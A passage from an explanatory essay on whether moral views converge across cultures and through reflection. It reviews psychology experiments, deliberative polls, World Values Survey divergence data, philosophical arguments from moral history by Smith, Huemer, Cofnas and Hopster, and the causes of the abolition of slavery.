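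Richard Shweder later described three kinds of moral concern, which he called autonomy (rights and harm), community (loyalty and the duties of one's role) and divinity (purity and the sacred). Bentahila and colleagues argue that Kohlberg's theory restricts morality to autonomy. If so, a lifetime of careful thought about community or divinity might do little to raise a person's stage in his theory.

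In another 1987 publication, Shweder and Nancy Much describe presenting an Indian version of the Heinz dilemma to a Hindu man they call Babaji. He said that the husband should not steal, because how long his wife lives is in God's hands, and because he could sell his land or even himself to pay for the drug. The interviewer kept offering reasons to steal, and Babaji kept answering them. An ordinary scorer would probably have placed him at a conventional stage, but Shweder and Much thought he had a sophisticated moral theory built on different premises. The interview supports Snarey's complaint about the scoring. It also shows that Babaji held to his views through at least a short series of objections.

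Babaji can't speak for everyone in Bhubaneswar. *Moral Development in Culture* describes critics who think researchers have exaggerated how uniform cultures are, and that individuals everywhere care about both independence and other people. For example, Turiel and Cecilia Wainryb found that many Druze women in Israel thought it unfair for husbands to control their wives' activities, though they often expected wives to obey because of the consequences of disobeying.

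This makes agreement between cultures easier to imagine, since some people in one culture may already agree with the other. But Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller mainly recorded what people in two cities thought, and did not test whether hearing the other side's reasons would bring people's views closer together.

### What arguments and time to think can do

Experiments in single countries have tested how new arguments affect people's views. In 1966 Turiel exposed children to moral reasoning from different stages of moral development. Sachdeva and colleagues report that reasoning one stage above a child's own advanced the child more than reasoning two stages above or one below. Children who heard higher-stage reasoning also came to reject lower-stage reasons. The defender of past philosophers needed to show that persuasion works better in one direction. Turiel's result is evidence that it does,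 but it concerns the form of children's reasoning, not their answers.

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene asked adults about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Some participants read a strong argument that this is acceptable, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so is irrelevant to the case. Others read a weak argument, that the world is better with more love in it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had to think for two minutes before they answered. So reflection can help people tell good arguments from bad ones, but here it also led some of them away from a judgment that people in most cultures share.

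Arguments can have longer effects too. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into groups that discussed either the ethics of eating meat or a different topic. Later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The students who had discussed meat also bought fewer meals with meat on campus.

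The arguments changed minds but did not bring the students closer to agreement. Two randomly chosen students from the other groups would give different answers about 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71), compared with about 49% for two who had discussed meat. The class may have been halfway to a new consensus, since a group that moves from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" has to pass through an even split, but it may also have stayed divided.

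If practice at reflection made people's conclusions more stable, irrelevant details should sway professional philosophers the least. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 by varying the order in which philosophers and other people read pairs of cases, such as the lever and bridge versions of the trolley problem. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards, so two philosophers could adjust their principles to fit judgments that differed only because they had read the cases in a different order.

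In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect of the cases' order and wording on their judgments. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less susceptible than other philosophers. These results count against the idea that philosophical training reliably leads people with similar starting points to the same conclusion. They are weaker evidence about years of study, during which a philosopher can return to the same cases in many different orders.

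Order effects would tend to cancel out between cultures if people everywhere considered the cases in random order, but they would matter more if each culture taught certain cases first. A child who hears many stories about devoted sons before any about impartial judges may come to treat the sons' devotion as the standard.

Neither Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments nor the ones on incest and meat compared cultures. In a 2025 study that did, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked more than 3,500 people in 12 countries, including Indigenous people in the Amazon, how they preferred to make difficult decisions. People tended to prefer their own intuition or deliberation to advice from friends or a crowd. This suggests that the preference for thinking for oneself is not peculiar to the West, but the researchers didn't measure what conclusions people reached that way.

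### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of citizens about an issue. The participants then read balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question experts, usually over a weekend, before answering the same questions again. Organisers have held these polls in dozens of countries, including China, Uganda and Mongolia.

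Participants often change their minds. At a poll in Texas in 2019, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. But a 2022 study of 21 deliberative polls by Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues found no routine movement towards agreement within the small groups, whose members became only slightly more alike. An earlier study by Christian List and colleagues found that deliberation can help people agree on what they disagree about. For example, they may come to see the options as ranging from more to less public spending, but still prefer different amounts.

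Most of these polls are difficult to compare across cultures because each is about local decisions. Citizens of Zeguo, in China, for example, considered which roads, parks and sewage works to build. Some polls have used the same questions with people from many countries. In 2009, 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change at Europolis, and in 2022 the technology company Meta organised online discussions about bullying in virtual spaces for more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. Polls like these could show whether views in different countries move closer together. However, their questions are mostly about policy, and participants can change their minds about a policy because they learn a new fact, without changing their values.

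Shared reading material also makes agreement hard to interpret. If Germans and Nigerians agree after studying the same briefing, good reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have just adopted its authors' views.

### Measuring the distance before and after

A study of convergence has to measure how far apart people are, not just whether they change their minds. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 70% of people in one and 30% in the other approve of framing an innocent man to prevent a riot. The table compares three possible effects of reflection.

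| | First country approves | Second country approves | Gap between countries | Chance that two people from the combined population disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| Both countries move the same way | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 42% |
| The countries become alike, but people stay divided | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| People converge | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 18% |

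The approval rate in each country changes by 20 points in both the second and third rows, so readers couldn't distinguish these outcomes if a study reported only the size of the changes. The gap between the countries also doesn't show whether people agree, because it disappears in the third row even though two randomly chosen people are as likely to disagree as before. Most people from both countries come to hold the same view only in the last row.

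The study also needs people in each country who answer twice without the arguments or the extra time, because answers can change on repetition alone, as the Nicaraguan villagers' did. A gap can also shrink by chance, especially if researchers chose the question because the first survey found an unusually large gap. If the gap is 40 points among people who didn't reflect and 12 among people who did, about 30% of the difference remains after reflection. This is an estimate of *k*, the share of a starting point that people keep, for that question and that amount of reflection.

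Such a study would have to be large. With 200 people in each of the four groups (reflecting and not reflecting, in both countries), the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 14 points, so a real reduction of 10 points could easily go undetected. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 4 points.

The choice of arguments matters as much as the number of people. If American philosophers write all the arguments, a smaller gap between the two cultures' views may show only that American arguments are persuasive, or that participants have guessed what the researchers want. Thinkers from both cultures should therefore write the arguments, and participants should read them in random order. Some participants should reflect alone and others in groups drawn from both cultures, since agreement that appears only in the mixed groups may come from politeness or pressure.

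Researchers would also have to question the same people again months later, because some may have returned to their old opinions once they were back among friends who share them, while others may have gone on thinking. As in the toy models, two measurements can't show whether a shrinking gap between cultures will close or has already levelled off.

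## Whether societies have converged, and why

Societies have argued about morality for centuries, and some of their disagreements have ended. Almost every large society once allowed slavery, and now every country's law forbids it. This record covers far more people and time than any experiment on reflection could, but it can't replace one, because nobody controlled what people read or who pressed them to change their minds. Two philosophers have used the record to argue that people are discovering moral truths.

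### Smith's and Huemer's arguments from history

Michael Smith took past moral agreement, such as that on slavery, as evidence that fully rational people would agree about morality, and inferred from this that there are moral truths. *The Moral Problem* (1994) also cites workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, on which disagreements once looked as hopeless as today's disputes. In a passage that Hassan quotes, Smith calls the truths on which people are converging "extremely unobvious".

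Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objected that Smith had not justified his confidence that the desires of fully rational people would converge. Smith has since given up this part of the argument. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each examine the other's premises and find satisfying grounds for rejecting them. We would have to know whose premises are right before we could say which philosopher reasons ideally, but Smith had hoped to establish what is right by asking what ideal reasoners would agree on. In 1994 he tried to avoid this circularity by excluding people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, and he now admits that he couldn't identify them without assuming the answer. He still thinks morality is objective, but now bases his argument on what it is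 to be an agent.

Smith's retraction doesn't affect the historical claim, and Huemer (2016) makes a much stronger version of it in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He argues that the whole world has been moving towards liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments gave up torture as a method of investigation, women won the vote, empires broke up, and about half of all countries became democracies.

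Huemer thinks these changes are too orderly to be a random walk. They concern many separate issues but fit one coherent outlook, and they have gone in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society. Genes can't explain changes this fast. The decline of racism in the 1960s, for example, wasn't caused by racists having fewer children. Saying that culture changed only restates what needs explaining. Huemer concludes that liberal values have spread because they are correct.

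Huemer thinks societies can approach the moral truth gradually, without anyone seeing all of it at once. A few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours, and they find it easier to accept a view close to their society's than one far from it. John Locke, for example, argued that governments should tolerate other religions, but he would not tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted his reform, later reformers could go further. Huemer expects such reformers to win because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to hold influential positions. But Aristotle, who was also influential, defended slavery.

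Huemer struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to a huge rise in imprisonment and to factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. These are changes in behavior more than in belief, so they don't refute Huemer, but they suggest that a list of liberal victories is not a fair sample of moral change.

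### Forty years of survey answers

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values grew more alike between 1981 and 2022, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures. For each of 40 questions, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the averages spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, which means that countries diverged on those questions.

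Countries have moved furthest apart on questions about personal freedom, including some of the questions closest to Huemer's idea of liberalism. The spread between countries' answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

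The average change was small. A typical country moved about 0.003 further from the world's median answer with each of the survey's seven waves, or less than 0.02 over the whole period. The divergence also levelled off. In 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not clearly change after that. Jackson and Medvedev got similar results when they allowed for Galton's problem. They caution that different questions might give a different result, and that the survey may miss some groups, such as Indigenous peoples.

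They also found that neighbouring countries had grown more alike. In the third wave, the first with nearly 50 countries in this analysis, the link between geographic closeness and similar values was weak (0.13, where 0 means no link). By the seventh wave it was 0.35. It could have risen partly because distant countries moved apart while neighbours stayed as they were. Either way, the pattern looks more like regional than universal convergence. But it is weak evidence about reflection, because shared television, religion and government policy can make neighbours alike without anyone thinking harder about morality.

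### How both records can be right

The World Values Survey and the longer historical record cover different questions. The survey has no question about whether slavery is justifiable, because hardly anyone would say yes. Researchers tend to ask about current disputes, so they miss those that have ended. Philosophers who list abolished practices make the opposite mistake by leaving out disputes that have only recently begun.

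Societies can also change in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Such a gap may be temporary. Suppose support for some liberal view rises from 10% to 90% in one country, by one percentage point a year. A second country follows the same path 40 years later, and a third starts when the second does but stops at 50%.

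| Year | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Surveys would show the other two countries falling behind the first for 40 years, then the gap holding steady for the next 40. Jackson and Medvedev found roughly this sequence. No one could tell until after year 80 whether a country was catching up or had stopped.

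Delay can't explain everything Jackson and Medvedev found. Average support for the liberal values that diverged most rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa, and Pakistanis and Australians moved in opposite directions on obedience. But earlier research they review found a worldwide rise in individualism. Huemer could add that he expects convergence over centuries, so four decades of divergence don't refute him. That is fair, but it also means recent surveys can do little to support him.

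So the long record supports a narrower claim than Huemer's. Governments everywhere have come to reject a few practices, above all the legal ownership of people. But since 1981, countries have not moved towards agreement about sex, family and death.

### Agreement without good reasons

Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that societies have converged, and asks whether they did so for good reasons. People can win arguments through eloquence or good looks. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. People also fear standing out. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. Their estimates differed widely at first but converged when they had to answer in front of a group.

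Some moral arguments also take place between people who are far from equal. A conquered people may have to send their children to the conqueror's schools and plead before judges who don't believe them. If their grandchildren share the conqueror's morals, we can't infer that the conqueror had better arguments.

People can also come to agree without any argument. People all over the world now buy the same phones and trainers, and nobody thinks this is because they discovered some truth. Rulers can also reward agreement or punish dissent. Medieval Muslim states gave non-Muslims a reason to convert by charging them a special tax, and Scandinavian nobles had much to gain from the wealth of Christian kingdoms. The descendants of people who converted for such reasons could sincerely believe in the religion.

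Smith had written that past disagreements ended "inter alia" (among other things) because of moral argument. Hassan thinks this phrase leaves Smith's argument without force, because the other things may have been the main causes. A realist can reply that a collection of local accidents would not produce such a broad pattern. Hassan answers with Nietzsche's suggestion that the weak majority in any hierarchy favours equality because it protects them from the strong. This could explain why equality spreads to new countries and new areas of life.

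Hassan holds that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the realist's argument, and doesn't claim that Nietzsche was right. But possibility alone seems insufficient. Smith and Huemer claim to have the best explanation, so a rival has to fit the evidence about as well as theirs does.

### Self-interest and sympathy

*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) offers a more detailed rival explanation. Nomadic hunter-gatherers don't let any man give orders to another, and Cofnas argues that our ancestors lived this way until farming produced large populations, armies and kings. Most people still disliked being bullied, and they demanded better treatment when they could. On this view, the modern trend is partly a return to older values. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* similarly suggests that people go back to the values of foragers as they grow richer.

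One group's success in claiming equal rights encourages others to try. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard someone read aloud the line in the new Massachusetts constitution that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman two years after the French revolutionaries issued their Declaration of the Rights of Man. The revolutionary government later executed her. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries kept the benefits of equality for themselves if they had recognised a moral truth about it.

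Cofnas adds that living in a safer, richer society makes people more sensitive to violence and readier to sympathise with others. Some of Huemer's trends may have occurred without any change in values. The American murder rate roughly halved after the 1990s, but Americans didn't come to disapprove of murder more strongly. Cofnas attributes the fall to better policing and social control.

This account helps to explain why foreigners have gained least, since they have little power over another country's government. The United States, for example, spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid. Self-interest is less useful for explaining why people campaign for farm animals, so Cofnas has to rely on sympathy. He argues that sympathy doesn't track moral truth either, because it evolved for helping relatives and trading favours.

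A realist can answer that eyes also evolved, and we trust them. But any explanation of why eyesight was useful to our ancestors has to mention the trees and predators they saw, while we can explain why sympathy was useful without mentioning that suffering is bad. Unless realists can say why sympathy would still be reliable, Cofnas has a good reply to Huemer's use of history, though not a proof that there are no moral truths.

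Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas undermines Huemer's argument for moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. But Arvan thinks the same history supports another kind of realism, in which moral truths are about how people can best achieve their own ends. Oppressed people are better off free, and their oppressors are better off without constant revolts. If both sides gradually learn this, then on this view they are discovering moral truths.

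Many philosophers would not call this view realism, since what serves people's ends depends on what they want. The view also limits how much agreement we should expect, since people with different ends, like the paperclip and staple societies, might agree on some rules and little else. An oppressor who could keep power safely for ever might have no reason to give it up. Arvan counts sympathy among the sources of people's ends, so an oppressor who felt sympathy would have a reason, but then the prediction depends on how sympathetic people are.

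### One wave, economics or conformity

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest three other possible causes of moral agreement. One is that liberal influence spread in a single wave, and a different influence could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian.

A second possibility is that liberal values suit industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. The third is that countries conform because shared standards make trade easier and war less likely. Conformity can turn into belief. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

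Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that Huemer's trends look like a striking coincidence only if we treat them as independent. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) after a war that had affected them all.

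Hopster also gives an important role to the demand for consistency, because someone who claims a right invites others to ask why they should not have it too. This is a kind of reflection, and it can happen whether or not there are moral truths.

Jackson and Medvedev's results help to decide between these explanations. If wealth alone made people liberal, Canada and Hong Kong should have stayed about equally far apart in their values, since income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. Richer European countries had values further from the world's median than poorer ones did, but there was no clear link of this kind in Asia or Africa. A worldwide pressure to conform should have reduced differences in values as trade grew, but they increased.

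The survey results fit better with a spread of Western influence that weakened with distance, or with Jackson and Medvedev's suggestion that growing wealth and power led some non-Western countries to reaffirm their traditions. But both explanations could fit many patterns, so it helps to look closely at one change.

### Why governments abolished slavery

People objected to slavery long before any government abolished it for good. Gregory of Nyssa did so in the fourth century. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says that just about every moral system has described slavery in some form as "against nature". Roman lawyers did so while enforcing the rights of slaveholders. Brown thinks people seldom act on their moral views when doing so would be difficult, and more often justify what makes them uncomfortable.

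Moral argument did help persuade Britain to abolish slavery. From 1787, campaigners, many of them Quakers, held meetings and published drawings of packed slave ships. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published a popular memoir in 1789. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament, although few stood to gain anything. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Even so, Brown has argued, including in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that abolition was not inevitable.

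Enslaved people hastened abolition by revolting. In 1791 they rose against their masters in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. French officials there proclaimed their freedom in 1793, partly because France needed their help against Spain and Britain. After Napoleon sent an army to retake control, the colony won its independence as Haiti. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined a revolt at the end of 1831, and many members of Parliament concluded that keeping slavery would be dangerous.

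This fits Cofnas's emphasis on self-interest, but people can want their own freedom without opposing slavery. In 1739 communities of escaped slaves in Jamaica made peace with the British and agreed to return later runaways. Haiti's 1805 constitution, however, abolished slavery forever. The Haitians had turned a demand for their own freedom into a rule for everyone, as we would expect from Hopster's account of consistency.

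Britain then pressed other countries to follow. Its navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed some 150,000 people. Brazil had banned the import of slaves in 1831 but hardly enforced the law until 1850, when British warships began seizing slave ships in Brazilian harbours. In 1873 the sultan of Zanzibar closed the slave market under threat of a blockade. These decisions are weak evidence of what Brazilians or Zanzibaris would have concluded on reflection. Brazil's abolition of slavery in 1888 is better evidence, because it followed a large Brazilian campaign, though mass escapes from the plantations also made slavery hard to maintain.

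Economic interests are harder to assess. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its sugar colonies were declining. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it. Even if Drescher is right, economic change may have made abolition easier to imagine. Hopster cites research by Nigel Pleasants, who found that the campaign could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery.

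Hopster counts this against Huemer, since many people had recognised that slavery was wrong well before they did anything about it. Huemer could answer that the alternative removed a motive for ignoring the truth. Both accounts fit the timing, so we can't use it to choose between them.

Opposition to slavery outside Europe is more useful for judging whether convergence is universal. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves. He complained that markets penned them up with cattle and horses, and quoted a Confucian saying that human beings are the noblest creatures. Gregory made a similar comparison with cattle more than three centuries later, and he could not have learned it from Wang Mang. But Wang Mang also wanted to weaken powerful landowners, his own government enslaved people as a punishment, and he withdrew the ban within a few years.

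In the seventeenth century the Korean Confucian scholar Yu Hyongwon criticised his country's hereditary slavery, arguing in part that people are all of one kind and should not treat one another as property. Korea freed most government slaves in 1801, when Europe had little influence there, although officials also wanted more taxpayers. In Timbuktu, Ahmad Baba argued in 1615 that black skin was no reason to enslave anyone, but he still allowed Muslims to enslave unbelievers captured in a lawful war.

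Tunisia's ruler abolished slavery in 1846, two years before France did so permanently in its colonies. He argued that many slaves had probably been free Muslims, whom Islamic law did not allow to be enslaved, and that masters were not treating slaves as the law required. He also had political reasons, and the British consul encouraged him.

These cases make it likely that people from very different starting points can find serious objections to slavery. They are weaker evidence that reflection leads everyone to reject slavery completely, because most of these critics accepted some form of it. The complete ban spread mainly through one connected series of events in which Britain had unusual power, so we can't count the laws against slavery in nearly 200 countries as independent judgments.

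How people defend the ban now also matters, since a belief that began under pressure can survive later reflection. When the Islamic State revived slavery in Iraq and Syria in 2014, more than 120 Muslim scholars condemned it, without military pressure, in an open letter that appealed to Islamic sources. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that nearly 28 million people were still in forced labour in 2021, but those who profit from it now usually hide it rather than defend it.

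### Would ethical agreement reflect how things are?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams contrasted ethics with science and doubted that even complete ethical agreement would reflect how things are. Geologists in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela agree that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the best explanation of their agreement includes the age of the Earth. Williams thought ethical agreement could not be explained this way. Petitions, revolts, warships and wages seem enough to explain why governments abolished slavery, without the further claim that slavery was unjust.

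Huemer replies that a fact can help to explain something without causing it. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, then we should expect people to recognise its injustice eventually and abolish it. Williams would not accept the first premise, which Huemer defends by comparing ethics with mathematics. Mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet people can discover them. The comparison shows that moral knowledge is possible, but moral thinkers have no way of settling disputes that is as widely accepted as proof, whose standards mathematicians largely agree on.

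The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave a more promising reply in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). He argued that slavery was unjust because it denied people's legitimate interests in well-being, autonomy and dignity, and that this denial also helped make it unstable, because enslaved people ran away, rebelled and won sympathy from others. Slavery's injustice therefore helps explain why it ended.

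An anti-realist can accept all of this except the word "legitimate". Slaveholders had interests too, and fought hard for them. If the outcome depended only on which side was stronger, it makes no difference whose interests were legitimate. Cohen's explanation works only if people with nothing to gain saw a difference between the slave's claim to freedom and the master's claim to property. Many of the British petitioners did, but most of them had grown up with the same Bible, which may be why they agreed.
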